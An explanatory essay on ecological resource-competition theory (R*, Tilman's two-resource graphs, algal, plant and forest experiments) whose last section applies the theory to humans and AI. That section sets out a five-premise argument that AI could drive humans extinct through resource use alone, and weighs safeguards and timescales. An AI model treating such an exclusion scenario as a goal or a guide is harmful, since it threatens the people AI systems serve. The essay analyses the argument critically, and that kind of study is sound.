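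The two groups largely agree on where the evidence comes from. Wilson and colleagues limited their conclusion to bacteria, phytoplankton and zooplankton, the small animals that drift in water. Miller and colleagues had found only five adequate tests on land, three of them from a single site. More recent papers describe similar limits. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* describes the experimental support as strong, but mostly from selected grassland and phytoplankton systems, because other systems are so hard to work with. *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* still calls direct tests of this kind of theory rare.

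Most of the experiments used organisms that reproduce quickly because they give results sooner. An alga that divides once a day can go through 70 generations in a summer, while the prairie plant experiments took five to eleven years. Any application to people has to rely on the few studies of organisms that reproduce slowly.

### Lake algae outdoors

Gallego and Narwani tested the rule in conditions closer to nature. In the summer of 2019 they filled 16 outdoor 110-litre tubs with water and algae from a Swiss lake. Some tubs were short of nitrogen, some of phosphorus and some of light, and a fourth group received a balanced supply. Rain and new organisms got in, and the temperature varied with the weather. Over ten weeks Gallego and Narwani recorded how each species' share of the community changed. They also isolated 21 strains of seven species and measured their R* for each resource in the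 laboratory.

Species with a lower R* for the scarce resource tended to increase their share, but R* accounted for only about 22 per cent of the variation in how shares changed. Most of that relationship came from two kinds of algae. *Desmodesmus armatus* had a low R* for all three resources and took over most of the tubs, while *Oocystis* had the highest R* on average and declined. Some of the other species had a low R* but did not gain. Gallego and Narwani concluded that R* may be useful only for telling very good competitors from very bad ones.

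Ten weeks may have been too short to show finer differences between the species. The researchers replaced ten litres in each tub every week, a loss rate of 0.013 per day. At that rate, a species that stopped dividing on the first day would still have had about 40 per cent of its cells at the end, if only washout removed them. The total quantity of algae had levelled off by the seventh week, but one species could still have been slowly replacing another.

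R* also changed during the experiment. Gallego and Narwani compared *D. armatus* from the original lake water with its descendants about 70 generations later. Descendants from the nitrogen-starved tubs had a lower R* for nitrogen, and those from the shaded tubs had a lower R* for light, as expected if natural selection favours cells that can live on less. In the phosphorus-starved tubs, R* for phosphorus rose, but *D. armatus* dominated there too. Its cells had become richer in phosphorus, and Gallego and Narwani suspect that selection had favoured storing phosphorus over dividing quickly. The usual growth curve doesn't include stored nutrients, so a species that stores them well can look like a poor competitor. Gallego and Narwani recommend measuring R* on organisms taken from the place where the prediction will apply.

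## Two limiting resources and the conditions for coexistence

Most of the experiments described so far kept one resource scarce and everything else plentiful. When two resources run short at once, each population has an R* value for each resource, and it may have the lower value for one but not the other. Tilman's 1980 article introduced a graph for predicting the outcome.

### Drawing the graph for essential resources

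Consider algae that need both nitrogen and phosphorus. These are essential resources, meaning that neither can replace the other: no amount of phosphorus lets a cell grow without nitrogen. Growth then depends on whichever nutrient is scarcer relative to the alga's needs:

(1/N) × dN/dt = min[f(R₁), g(R₂)] − m

N and m are as before, R₁ is the level of nitrogen, and R₂ is the level of phosphorus. f(R₁) is the growth rate the nitrogen would allow if phosphorus were plentiful, g(R₂) is the growth rate the phosphorus would allow if nitrogen were plentiful, and "min" means the smaller of the two rates. Tilman cites some direct evidence for this rule. The biologist Droop had proposed that the effects of two scarce nutrients multiply, but when he grew a marine alga short of both vitamin B12 and phosphate, the minimum rule fitted better.

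On a graph with nitrogen on the horizontal axis and phosphorus on the vertical axis, the point (8, 3) means 8 units of nitrogen and 3 of phosphorus. If species 1 needs at least 1 unit of nitrogen and 3 of phosphorus to replace its losses, its zero-growth line is an L with its corner at (1, 3), one arm running straight up and the other straight to the right. Nitrogen is limiting on the vertical arm, where extra phosphorus makes no difference, and phosphorus is limiting on the horizontal arm. The population grows at any point above and to the right of the L, and shrinks at any point below or to the left of it.

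The supply point, which now has one level for each nutrient, goes at (13, 13). If it lay below or to the left of the L, species 1 could not live there. The last part of the graph is the consumption vector, an arrow showing the proportions in which the species uses up the two nutrients. If species 1 takes 2 units of phosphorus for every unit of nitrogen, its proportions are (1, 2), and the arrow points one square left and two squares down.

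By itself, species 1 would settle where the path along its arrow from the supply point meets the L. The path runs through (12, 11) and (11, 9) to (8, 3), where consumption matches supply and growth matches losses. The path is straight only if both nutrients recover at the same rate after consumers draw them down, which Tilman assumes for convenience.

### Two species on the same graph

Species 2 is the mirror image of species 1. It needs nitrogen and phosphorus levels of (3, 1) and consumes them in proportions of (2, 1). Species 1 therefore has the lower R* for nitrogen, and species 2 has the lower R* for phosphorus. Their zero-growth lines cross at (3, 3), the only point where both populations can hold steady. At that point, phosphorus limits species 1 and nitrogen limits species 2.

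Two lines run up and to the right from (3, 3), with slopes that match the proportions in which each species consumes the two resources. The slope is 2 for species 1 and 1/2 for species 2. If the supply point lies between these lines, the two species coexist.

The table shows the nutrient levels each species would leave behind when growing alone. Another species can invade if both levels are above what it needs.

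| Supply point (nitrogen, phosphorus) | Species 1 alone leaves | Species 2 alone leaves | Outcome together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (13, 13) | (8, 3) | (3, 8) | Both persist |
| (20, 6) | (18.5, 3) | (10, 1) | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
| (13, 7) | (11, 3) | (3, 2) | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
| (30, 13) | (25, 3) | (6, 1) | Species 2 excludes species 1 |

With a supply point of (13, 13), each species leaves enough of both nutrients for the other to invade, so the two coexist and nutrient levels settle at (3, 3). If species 1 then increases, phosphorus falls more than nitrogen because species 1 takes twice as much of it. Phosphorus limits species 1, so the increase reduces species 1's own growth more than species 2's, and species 1 shrinks back. The same reasoning applies to species 2 and nitrogen.

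At a supply point of (20, 6), phosphorus is so scarce that it limits both species. The ordinary R* rule then applies to phosphorus, and species 2 wins because its R* is lower.

In the third row, the supply point is (13, 7). Species 2 by itself is limited by nitrogen, not phosphorus, and draws nitrogen down to 3. In doing so it also lowers phosphorus to 2, and species 1 needs 3. Species 2 therefore drives species 1 out, even though each species is limited by a different nutrient. Coexistence also depends on how much each population uses of the resource that limits the other, and on how much of that resource the environment supplies. An argument that humans and AI can coexist because they are limited by different resources would also have to show that use and supply allow it.

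In the fourth row, nitrogen has been added to the water in which the two species were coexisting. The nitrogen itself does not harm species 1, which could live at those levels without a competitor. But the extra nitrogen allows species 2 to multiply, and its larger population reduces the phosphorus to 1. In this example, species 1 disappears once the nitrogen supply exceeds 23. Doubling both nutrients to (26, 26) would instead leave more of both species. Increasing the supply of a single limiting resource did not change which species won, but when there are two limiting resources, increasing only one can change the outcome.

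Tilman proved that two conditions matter for coexistence whatever the class of resource, and the position of the supply point adds a third:

- The zero-growth lines cross, which for essential resources means that each species has the lower R* for a different resource.
- Each species, compared with the other, uses proportionately more of the resource that limits its own growth.
- The supply point lies between the two lines drawn from the crossing along the consumption vectors.

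The proof also needs the proportions in which each species feeds to stay nearly constant when resource levels change slightly.

### Using up what the rival needs

If the consumption vectors are swapped, species 1 uses nitrogen and phosphorus in proportions of (2, 1) and species 2 in proportions of (1, 2). With everything else unchanged and a supply point of (13, 13), species 1 alone now brings the levels to (1, 7). Species 2 needs a nitrogen level of 3, so it can't invade. Species 2 alone brings the levels to (7, 1), which is too little phosphorus for species 1. Since neither species can invade the other, the one that starts ahead wins.

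The point (3, 3) is still an equilibrium, but it is unstable. If species 1 gains a few extra cells, they use mainly nitrogen, the resource that limits species 2. Species 2 then declines and leaves more phosphorus unused, and since phosphorus limits species 1, species 1 increases further. The winner therefore depends on the starting numbers of each species, which is never true under the R* rule for one resource.

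Organisms usually have little reason to feed like this. Tilman assumes that plants take up essential nutrients in roughly the proportions they need, because taking more brings no extra growth and may be a disadvantage. But excess uptake can help an organism if it harms a competitor. Suppose that species 1 goes back to its original proportions of (1, 2), but species 2 starts taking 3 units of phosphorus for every unit of nitrogen without needing any more than before. From (13, 13), species 2 now draws the nutrients down to (9, 1), which leaves too little phosphorus for species 1, and species 2 can still invade when species 1 is established. Species 2 is therefore certain to win, whereas before the two species coexisted. Tilman calls this hoarding or luxury consumption and suggests that it may be an important competitive strategy. Ecologists count it as a form of interference, but the graph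 can represent it because it harms the competitor by reducing the resource.

### Substitutable resources

Two resources are substitutable if either can support a population without the other, as two kinds of food often can. The zero-growth line then meets both axes, and it is straight if a fixed amount of one resource always replaces a fixed amount of the other.

In a hypothetical example, mice and voles both eat acorns and beechnuts. The mice can just persist on an acorn level of 4 with no beechnuts, or on a beechnut level of 8 with no acorns. The voles need an acorn level of 8 or a beechnut level of 4. On a graph of the two food levels, the combinations that just sustain each species form a straight line, and the two lines cross where both foods are at about 2.7. Whether the animals can coexist there depends on why the mice do better on acorns.

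Mice might find acorns twice as easily as beechnuts, and voles might find beechnuts twice as easily as acorns. At the crossing point, mice would then eat two acorns for every beechnut, and voles two beechnuts for every acorn. Each animal would mostly eat the food that adds most to its growth, so the second condition would hold and a wedge of supply points would support both species.

Alternatively, both animals might eat whatever nuts they come across, but mice get twice as much nourishment from an acorn as from a beechnut, and voles the reverse. The zero-growth lines are the same as before, but both animals now eat the foods in the same proportions, so their consumption vectors coincide and the wedge closes. Tilman notes that coexistence is possible here only on an infinitely thin line, so in practice one species wins.

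Vincent and colleagues (1996) reached the same result in a more general model. When substitutable foods are mixed together, only differences in how readily consumers encounter them can allow coexistence. When the foods lie in separate places, differences in how consumers handle them or turn them into growth can also allow coexistence. For essential resources, only differences in how consumers turn them into growth can allow it.

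A change in supply also has opposite effects in the two cases. Extra acorns favour the mice, which compete better for acorns. In the algal example, extra nitrogen favoured species 2, the worse competitor for nitrogen, because it made phosphorus the limiting nutrient. So to predict the effect of increasing a resource's supply, one has to know whether the competitors could use another resource in its place.

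Foods are rarely perfect substitutes. People who eat certain beans together with rice get about 40 per cent more usable protein than if they ate the same amounts separately, because each food supplies amino acids that the other lacks. On the graph, the zero-growth line for such complementary foods bows in towards the origin. The line bows outwards for two foods that are worse eaten together than either is alone, for instance because their toxins reinforce each other.

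Two resources can support no more than two species at any one supply point, but the supply varies from place to place. For essential resources, Tilman graphed five species whose ranking as competitors for one resource is the reverse of their ranking for the other. Different pairs coexist at different supply points, so all five can persist in a landscape that is patchy enough. If consumers switch completely to whichever of two foods is currently better, only two such species can persist in total, however patchy the landscape.

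### Testing the predictions

In Tilman's experiments with *Asterionella* and *Cyclotella*, the two diatoms coexisted when each was short of a different nutrient. The graph predicts when this happens. At a loss rate of 0.25 a day, the zero-growth lines cross at 1.9 micromoles of silicate and 0.2 of phosphate per litre. Silicate limits *Asterionella* at that point, and *Asterionella* uses 87 units of silicate for each unit of phosphate, compared with 6.2 for *Cyclotella*. The second condition therefore holds by a large margin, and the wedge is wide. The experimental outcomes closely matched the predictions. The same model explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in the two species' relative abundance along a natural gradient in Lake Michigan, although Tilman had to assume that both had the same loss rate there and that the nutrients were near a steady state.

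Sommer (1986), in *Nitrate- and silicate-competition among antarctic phytoplankton*, started with whole natural communities instead of a chosen pair of species. He put plankton from two Antarctic sites, each with more than 30 species of diatom, into flasks kept just above freezing. He varied the ratio of silicate to nitrate from 2.6 to 425 and used three loss rates. One starting community was 80 per cent *Corethron criophilum* by volume and the other was 75 per cent *Thalassiosira antarctica*, yet after about four to five weeks almost the same species had won in both series. This is good evidence that initial abundance did not determine the winners.

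Sommer then measured the growth curves of five species and drew Tilman's graph for them. *Corethron* grew well on very little nitrate but needed a lot of silicate, while the tiny *Nitzschia cylindrus* was much better at using scarce silicate. As predicted, *Corethron* won at the highest ratio of silicate to nitrate at the low and medium loss rates, and coexisted with *Thalassiosira subtilis* at a ratio of 14 and the lowest loss rate.

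The graph was wrong in at least three of the nine combinations of ratio and loss rate. In one, *N. cylindrus* still made up about a third of the biomass when *T. subtilis* should have displaced it completely. In two others, a sparse population of one species seemed to survive at a loss rate that should have washed out every species. The article is inconsistent about a fourth case. Sommer considered these deviations minor, which seems fair because the supply points lay close to the boundaries on the graph.

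The larger weakness is that he measured only species that had flourished in the flasks. The experiment tests whether the graph can match the successful species to the different conditions, but not whether it could have identified them among the original thirty. Measurement error can also be a serious obstacle. *Phytoplankton competition along a gradient of dilution rates* reports another set of competition experiments, with algae from Lake Constance, whose outcomes did not contradict the growth curves. But the estimates of how well each species grew on scarce phosphorus were too imprecise for a satisfactory prediction.

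Rothhaupt's 1988 rotifer experiments also supported the two-resource theory. They matter because most other evidence concerns dissolved nutrients, which plants and algae cannot substitute for one another.

The best-known application on land is to dandelions. *Biological weed control via nutrient competition* (Tilman, Tilman and colleagues, 1999) examined the Park Grass plots, which have received different fertilisers since 1856. Potassium fertiliser was associated with a 17- to 20-fold increase in the dandelions' share of the vegetation in records from 1914 to 1976, and a 4- to 7-fold increase in the early 1990s. Dandelion seed falls on all the plots every year, so a lack of seed can't explain the difference. One plot that received only ammonium sulphate, a nitrogen fertiliser, had no dandelions and was 91 per cent bent grass and red fescue.

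Tilman and colleagues propose an explanation that works like the fourth row of the table. If dandelions compete well for nitrogen but badly for potassium, adding nitrogen lets the grasses multiply and use up the potassium. Lawn owners with potassium-poor soil could then suppress dandelions by choosing a fertiliser without potassium.

The supporting evidence is suggestive. In a greenhouse, dandelions contained more potassium than any of five grasses, and on 19 untreated lawns in Minnesota, dandelions covered more ground where their leaves were richer in potassium. But greenhouse plants deprived of potassium showed similar losses in both dandelions, which grew to 81 per cent of their normal weight, and red fescue, supposedly the strong competitor, which grew to 84 per cent. The researchers never grew the plants together to test which competed better for potassium. They also mention that dandelions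 may persist by colonising bare ground rather than by competing well for nitrogen. The old plots have little replication, and ammonium sulphate also acidifies soil, which may have favoured the grasses.

In the review by Miller and colleagues described earlier, 13 of 16 adequate tests supported the prediction that the dominant species changes with the ratio of resources. That is a better record than the R* prediction had in the same review, but the ratio prediction is also easier to satisfy, because an experimenter can confirm that dominance changes along a gradient without having predicted the winner at each point. Neither Sommer's flasks nor the dandelion plots show that the second condition, about proportions of use, determines whether competitors coexist or the one with a head start wins. To show that, somebody would have to find competitors that violate this condition and check that the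 one with a head start wins.

### Ratios or total amounts

The ratio of resources is a good guide to which species win only when the supply of both resources is well above the levels the species need. In the example above, both species persist at a supply point of (40, 34), but species 2 wins at (4, 3.4), which has the same ratio. Ecologists often summarise the theory by saying that the ratio determines which species win, but this is only approximately true, even in Tilman's model.

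Sommer noted in a summary of freshwater work that cyanobacteria, which can form toxic blooms, tend to win in laboratory experiments when nitrogen is scarce relative to phosphorus and there is little silicate. Several comparisons of lakes have linked cyanobacteria to a low ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus, but about as many have found that the total amount of either nutrient is a better predictor. Which predictor is better affects how a lake should be managed, because a manager can change the ratio by adding nitrogen but can reduce the total only by keeping nutrients out.

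Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012), in *The Nutrient-Load Hypothesis*, argue that both findings can be right because light is a third limiting resource. In their model, a lake with few nutrients has few algae and clear water, so the algae compete for nitrogen and phosphorus, and the ratio of the two determines which species win. Adding nutrients produces more algae, which shade one another. Eventually light becomes limiting throughout the water, and the species that can live on the least light wins whatever the ratio. Between these extremes, nutrients limit growth near the surface and light limits it further down. Light becomes limiting at lower nutrient levels in deep or murky lakes than in shallow, clear ones.

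The model also explains how researchers could mistake an effect of light for an effect of the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus. Suppose that cyanobacteria are the better competitors for both nitrogen and light, and that phosphorus runs into a lake already rich in nutrients. The ratio falls and cyanobacteria take over, as the ratio theory predicts. But in the model they win because the water has become darker, and they would also have won if both nutrients had risen together and the ratio had stayed the same.

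Brauer and colleagues cite two experiments that are consistent with the hypothesis, though neither was designed to test it. In each, a cyanobacterium dominated in dim light at every ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus, whereas in bright light the ratio affected which species did well. Sommer (1994) found a result that is less consistent with the hypothesis. He grew 11 marine species at a range of silicate-to-nitrate ratios under different light intensities and day lengths. Diatoms replaced flagellates (algae that swim with whip-like threads) at the same ratio in all light conditions, but light affected which species won within each group. The ratio may therefore better predict which broad group wins when the groups have very different needs, such as diatoms and algae that use no silicate, than which species wins within a group.

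Light may also provide a real example of competition in which each species takes more of the resource that limits the other. Brauer and colleagues cite laboratory work on five freshwater species in which the best competitors for light also absorbed the most light. Such a species darkens the water and shuts out rivals that are better at competing for nutrients. If those rivals establish first, they can keep nutrients too low for it to invade. When Brauer and colleagues gave nine model species this combination of traits, two or even three different communities could each persist under the same conditions at intermediate nutrient levels, depending on which species were abundant at the start. When the best competitors for light absorbed less of it than other species, the model produced stable coexistence instead. In 2012 they judged that there were too few measurements to tell which case is more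 likely in nature.

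## When the lowest R* does not decide the outcome

The R* rule assumes that resources are well mixed. In a stirred vessel, every cell meets the same level of the limiting resource, so one population can harm another only by lowering that level. The assumption fails in a forest, where a tree gets sunlight before the seedling below it and could win even if its leaves needed far more light than the seedling's. The rule's other assumptions can also fail, sometimes to the benefit of the population with the higher R*.

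### Getting to the resource first

Taking a resource before it reaches a rival is called pre-emption. A solar panel pre-empts light from the ground beneath it just as a tree does. Among plants, pre-emption tends to make competition size-asymmetric, which means that larger plants get more than their size alone would entitle them to. If two plants have sizes B₁ and B₂, the first one's share of the resource is

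B₁ᶿ / (B₁ᶿ + B₂ᶿ)

where θ measures the asymmetry. When θ is 1, a plant twice the size of its neighbour gets two-thirds of the resource, in proportion to its size. When θ is 2 it gets four-fifths, and at much higher values it gets almost everything.

Vojtech, Turnbull and Hector (2007), in *Differences in Light Interception in Grass Monocultures Predict Short-Term Competitive Outcomes*, tested for this kind of asymmetry in five meadow grasses on rich, well-watered soil. They grew single plants of each species inside rings of every species, and compared the results with how much light each species intercepted when grown alone. If competition were proportional, a neighbour that intercepted 10 per cent more light than the central plant's own species would reduce that plant's weight by about 9 per cent. The relationship fitted to light measurements from ten weeks after sowing implies a loss of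 about 17 per cent. When the researchers tied back the tallest neighbours with netting, the two shortest species grew 47 per cent heavier on average. The experiment lasted only 18 weeks, so it shows suppression rather than exclusion, and other resources may have played a part.

These results make it harder to interpret the 11-year prairie experiment described earlier, in which I*, the light left at ground level, helped predict the winners. The species that intercepts the most light leaves the least beneath it, so it would have the lowest I* whether it won by tolerating deep shade or by casting it. In Huisman's algal cultures, constant mixing stopped any species from staying on top, so tolerance of dim light could decide the contest. Meadow plants stay in place, so one species can remain above the others and could win by shading them.

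Adams, Purves and Pacala (2007), in *Understanding height-structured competition in forests*, found that trees have an equivalent of R* for light only when all the species' crowns let through the same amount of light. The model then ranks species, whatever their other differences, by the height at which each species' trees enter the canopy when it grows alone in a settled forest. The species with the greatest such height wins, because saplings of other species must grow that tall in its shade.

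When crowns also differ in how much light they let through, there may be no single number that ranks the species, because a sapling's prospects depend on both how dark the shade is and how high the shade reaches. The model can then produce exclusion, coexistence or founder control, in which the species that establishes first keeps the other out.

Tolerance of low light still matters in forests because every tree starts small. *Which demographic processes control competitive equilibria?* cites evidence from around the world that species with shade-tolerant saplings can come to dominate. Rapid growth matters more in young forests. According to *Forest structure drives changes in light heterogeneity during tropical secondary forest succession*, the drop in light below the treetops is steepest early in regrowth, so a little extra height then brings a lot of extra light.

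Craine and colleagues argued in 2005 that plants compete for soil nutrients by pre-emption too. *Countdown#2* (2009), a post on a blog about wild plants, summarises the argument. Nutrients diffuse slowly through soil, so the plant with the most root length in a given volume intercepts most of the supply. On this view, the low nitrate level under a strong competitor is a by-product of its dense roots, and its neighbours decline because the supply never reaches them.

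Wedin and Tilman's grass experiment counts against the simplest version of this idea, because little bluestem took over ground that other grasses already occupied. But a newcomer that can maintain more root on the same supply could gradually outgrow the resident, so the experiment doesn't rule out pre-emption through root length. The blog post proposes replacing R* with a measure based on supply per unit of root length. This may be much the same rule in different units if the winner is still the plant that can maintain its roots on the least supply.

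Tilman replied to Craine and colleagues in *Resource competition and plant traits* (2007). Ray Dybzinski, Tilman's co-author on the 11-year experiment, later took Craine's side on nutrients. In *Mechanisms of plant competition for nutrients, water and light* (2013), Craine and Dybzinski treat water as the exception, since the plants that can withstand the driest soil generally win. They also argue that competition has led plants to grow more roots and taller stems than would be best without rivals. Pre-emption can therefore favour plants that put more growth into capturing a resource over plants that can live on little of it.

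### The paradox of the plankton

In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson described what became known as the paradox of the plankton. In theory, as Tilman recounts, the number of coexisting species should not exceed the number of limiting resources, but most lakes contain many times more species of algae than limiting nutrients. Hutchinson's main explanation was that lakes change too quickly for one species to exclude the others. If exclusion takes about as long as a change of season, conditions may start to favour another species before the first has displaced its rivals. Exclusion took more than two months even in the chemostat example, and few lakes stay the same for that long.

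Fluctuations can also change which population has the advantage on average. Suppose that the resource in that example spends half the time at 0 and half at 5. B grows at 0.50 per day in the good periods and so averages 0.25, which just covers its losses. A grows at 0.56 in the good periods and averages 0.28, so it increases by nearly 3 per cent a day. B has the lower R*, but its growth levels off at a lower resource level, so it gains less when the resource is abundant.

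Competitors can create such fluctuations themselves. Armstrong and McGehee showed this in 1980 with a model of two consumers that eat the same living prey. When the consumer with the lower R* is common, it eats so much that the prey collapses. Its own numbers then fall, and the prey recovers. The other consumer makes better use of plentiful prey, so it increases. As it becomes common, the fluctuations shrink, and the steadier conditions favour the first consumer again. Both can therefore persist indefinitely on one resource. This is compatible with Rapaport and Veruete's proof for the chemostat, because a pump supplies the chemostat's resource at a steady rate, whereas living prey must breed to recover.

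Even when the supply is steady, populations can fluctuate if there are at least three resources. Huisman and Weissing (1999), in *Biodiversity of plankton by species oscillations and chaos*, modelled algae competing for essential nutrients under constant conditions. They chose species that would replace one another in a cycle. As each species became common, it ran short of the nutrient for which the next species was the better competitor. These cycles left openings for additional species, and in the simulations nine species persisted on three resources and twelve on five.

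Schippers and colleagues (2001) found that this kind of coexistence was rare among the species they simulated and that newcomers could easily disrupt it. The model still shows that constant conditions don't guarantee exclusion, but it is weaker evidence about why real lakes are diverse. Tilman wrote in 1999 that theorists had found many possible solutions to the paradox, but "the mystery remains". Ecologists still didn't know, for example, how hundreds of plant species coexist on one hectare of rainforest or prairie.

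### Refuges and structured resources

A refuge is a place where the weaker competitor can persist because the stronger one can't reach it or does badly there. Suppose a narrow tube connects two chemostats of equal size, each with a supply point of 10. The slow one has a loss rate of 0.25, at which B wins, and the fast one has a loss rate of 0.5, at which A wins. If only a few cells drift through the tube, A persists in the fast vessel at about six cells per unit of volume. Some of A's cells keep drifting into the slow vessel, where they dwindle.

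A refuge has to stay fairly separate to work, so a wider tube can destroy it. If the liquid mixes freely, both populations face an average loss rate of 0.375. A's R* is then 2.4 and B's is 1.67, so B eliminates A from both vessels.

A weaker competitor can also survive by reaching empty ground quickly. In a 1994 model, Tilman divided a habitat into many small sites. The stronger competitor displaces the weaker one from any site it reaches, but deaths keep emptying sites at a rate m. If the stronger competitor colonises at a rate c₁, it eventually holds a fraction 1 − m/c₁ of the sites. A weaker competitor with the same death rate can survive if its own colonisation rate, c₂, is greater than c₁²/m. For example, with m at 0.1 per year and c₁ at 0.2, the stronger species leaves half of the sites unoccupied, and the weaker one survives if it colonises faster than 0.4 per year.

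Competitors can also divide a resource by age. *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (Girel and Richard, 2026) models two consumers of a resource, such as red blood cells, that arrives at a constant rate and then ages. The malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* prefers young cells, while *Plasmodium malariae* mainly attacks mature ones. If two consumers have the same age preferences, one displaces the other unless they are exactly matched. If their preferences differ enough, both can persist whatever their starting numbers.

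In one of Girel and Richard's examples, a specialist eats only items aged 2 to 7, while a generalist eats items up to age 20 and has an adjustable favourite age. The generalist wins if its favourite age is below about 9.6, and the specialist wins if it is above about 11.8. Both survive if it is between those values.

The same model can produce pre-emption. If two consumers differ only in the age at which they take each item, only the one that takes items younger survives. The constant supply matters here because taking every item young does not reduce future deliveries. Girel and Richard suggest that the best strategy could differ if the resource had to reproduce or if older items were more nourishing.

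### Shared enemies

A predator that eats both competitors can reverse their ranking. In *Simple rules for interspecific dominance in systems with exploitative and apparent competition*, Holt, Grover and Tilman (1994) derived a counterpart to the R* rule for populations limited by a shared predator instead of a resource. The population that can sustain itself with the most predators present wins. It supports more predators than its rival can withstand, which harms the rival even if the two never compete for food.

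When a resource and a predator are both limiting, a population that can live on less of the resource may still lose because it is easier to catch. Suppose predators kill 5 per cent of A and 15 per cent of B each day, in addition to the usual loss rate of 0.25. A's R* rises from 1.33 to 1.71, and B's rises from 0.71 to 2.00, so A now has the advantage.

The number of predators depends on how much prey there is, so the supply of the resource matters more than under the simple rule. B wins when the supply is low, because there are few prey and therefore few predators. A high supply supports enough predators for A to win, and both may survive at intermediate levels.

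### Poison and fences

Interference can also let a population with a higher R* win. Suppose A releases a poison that harms only B. Where A is established first, B could increase by about 9 per cent a day without the poison. If the poison kills B faster than that, B can't invade, and A keeps its position despite its higher R*. But where B is established first, a few A cells produce too little poison to matter, and they die out as before.

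Lin Chao and Bruce Levin reported a similar pattern in 1981, using *Escherichia coli* that produced colicin, a toxin that kills related strains. In liquid culture, the producers had an advantage over a sensitive strain only if they made up more than about 2 per cent of the population. In soft agar, where the bacteria grew as separate colonies, they had an advantage even when rare. Each producer colony killed the sensitive cells around it and could use the nutrients in the cleared space. Spatial separation, which protected the weaker competitor in the connected vessels, helped the producers here.

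A competitor can also keep rivals away from a resource without killing them, as a magpie does at a garden feeder. A low R* doesn't help a rival that can't reach the resource.

Fluctuations and refuges can therefore save a population that would lose under the R* rule, as long as it does well at some times or in some places. Shared enemies help whichever population withstands them better. Pre-emption and interference hurt a population that gets the resource last or can't defend its access to it, and a low R* does little to help that population if too little of the resource reaches it.

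## Applying R* to humans and AI: the argument for exclusion

The R* rule compares two populations, so anyone who applies it to humans and AI must first decide what to count. The obvious unit for humans is a person, with births adding to the population and deaths reducing it. AI has to be counted by working hardware, because copying a program takes almost no resources. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, therefore count a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, as one individual. A model that needs ten times as much compute counts as ten individuals.

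On this definition, the AI population is the installed computing capacity and the machinery that keeps it running. It grows through purchases and shrinks through breakdown, permanent shutdown and obsolescence. Obsolescence has no close human parallel. An owner may scrap a working chip because a newer one does more calculations with the same electricity, so AI's loss rate depends partly on how fast the technology improves.

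The two loss rates are probably very different. If hardware lasts five years on average, a steady stock loses 20 per cent a year. People live for about 73 years on average, which in a steady population means a loss of 1.4 per cent a year. A high loss rate raises R*, but so does a low maximum growth rate, and even in the fastest-growing countries births add only about 5 per cent a year. Suppose that a unit of hardware could, at best, earn enough to buy another within a year. The formula K × m / (μmax − m), where K is the resource level at which a population grows at half its maximum rate, then gives an R* of 0.25 times K for AI and 0.38 times K for humans. So short-lived hardware would not necessarily give AI the higher R*. The ranking would depend on each population's K, which nobody has measured for either of them.

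### What each side needs

A direct need is something the population itself uses, and a derived need is something used to supply a direct need, such as the diesel in a farmer's tractor.

| Population | Direct need | What goes into supplying it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Food | Farmland, sunlight, water, fertiliser, fuel |
| Humans | Fresh water | Rain, rivers and aquifers, power for pumping and treatment |
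| Humans | Breathable air | Plants and algae, limits on pollution |
| Humans | A narrow temperature range | Shelter, fuel, electricity, a habitable climate |
| AI | Chips | Factories, very pure water, silicon, metals, electricity |
| AI | Electricity | Power stations or solar panels, land, fuel, copper |
| AI | Cooling | Water or additional electricity, surroundings that can take up the heat |
| AI | Replacement parts | Factories, metals, transport |

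The direct needs barely overlap, since people can't eat electricity and data centres don't use wheat. The overlap is in the last column, which lists land, water, energy and metals for both. Humans and AI would therefore compete mostly over derived needs, which are less fixed than an alga's need for phosphate. Doubling a field's yield halves the land needed for each meal, and halving the energy a chip uses per calculation halves the land needed to supply that energy. Many derived needs are also substitutable. Electricity can come from sunlight, wind or uranium, and seawater can replace river water if there is enough energy to remove the salt.

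Farmland and electricity have owners and prices, unlike the nutrient in a chemostat. The nearest equivalent of R* in a market is the break-even price, the highest price of an input at which a user can persist.

R* is also much lower than the resource level people need to live comfortably, and most people in rich countries consume far more than they need to maintain their population. AI could make people much poorer without coming close to excluding them.

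### The argument in five premises

The argument that AI would exclude humans through resource use alone needs all of the following:

1. Scarcity of the same resource limits both humans and AI.
2. AI can persist at levels of that resource that are too low for humans.
3. Humans have no separate supply.
4. Nothing keeps AI's use of the resource below the point at which humans die out.
5. The process continues long enough to finish.

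Like Moravec's argument, this one does not depend on AI being hostile. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post for AI risk researchers, describes several scenarios of this general kind, in which AI leads to human extinction without any single human or machine agency causing it.

The usual reason to expect a common limit is growth. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) suggests that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3 per cent a year to 15. Use would then double every five years instead of every 23, and at that pace even enormous supplies would run out within decades. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the growth continuing. Human population growth slowed in the late twentieth century without a worldwide shortage forcing it to, and growth in demand for computing might also slow.

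The premise about restraint has no counterpart among algae, which can't agree to limit their use of phosphate. People can pass laws to limit resource use, but the laws would have to last. If a safeguard had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 50 per cent chance of lasting 70 years. A failure might be reversible, though, because human numbers fall slowly unless the shortage is severe, and people could restore the safeguard in the meantime if they still had the power.

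How quickly the human population falls depends on how scarcity acts. Famine can kill within months. But if scarcity only made children harder to afford, so that women had 1.5 on average instead of the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population stable, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the one before. The population would then take roughly 600 years to fall to a thousandth of its size. Chips and farming methods would change many times in that period, and the R* values would change with them. Hutchinson's explanation for the diversity of plankton, that conditions may change before exclusion is complete, would then apply to people too.

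### Whether scarcity limits either population now

For most of humanity, no resource is currently limiting. Birth rates are lowest in rich countries, where most people can buy all the food and water they need. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Infinite Growth on a Finite Planet* describes fertility as falling rapidly nearly everywhere. Doubling the wheat supply would not raise the birth rate in Italy or Japan. The exceptions are places where hunger and dirty water still kill many children.

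This weakens the argument less than it seems to. In the chemostat example, the resource was plentiful for both populations at first, and their own growth made it scarce. Someone who expects exclusion can reply that AI is still at that early stage. But then the premise of a shared limit is a forecast, and a fairly demanding one, because AI would have to use up a large surplus before scarcity limited human numbers at all.

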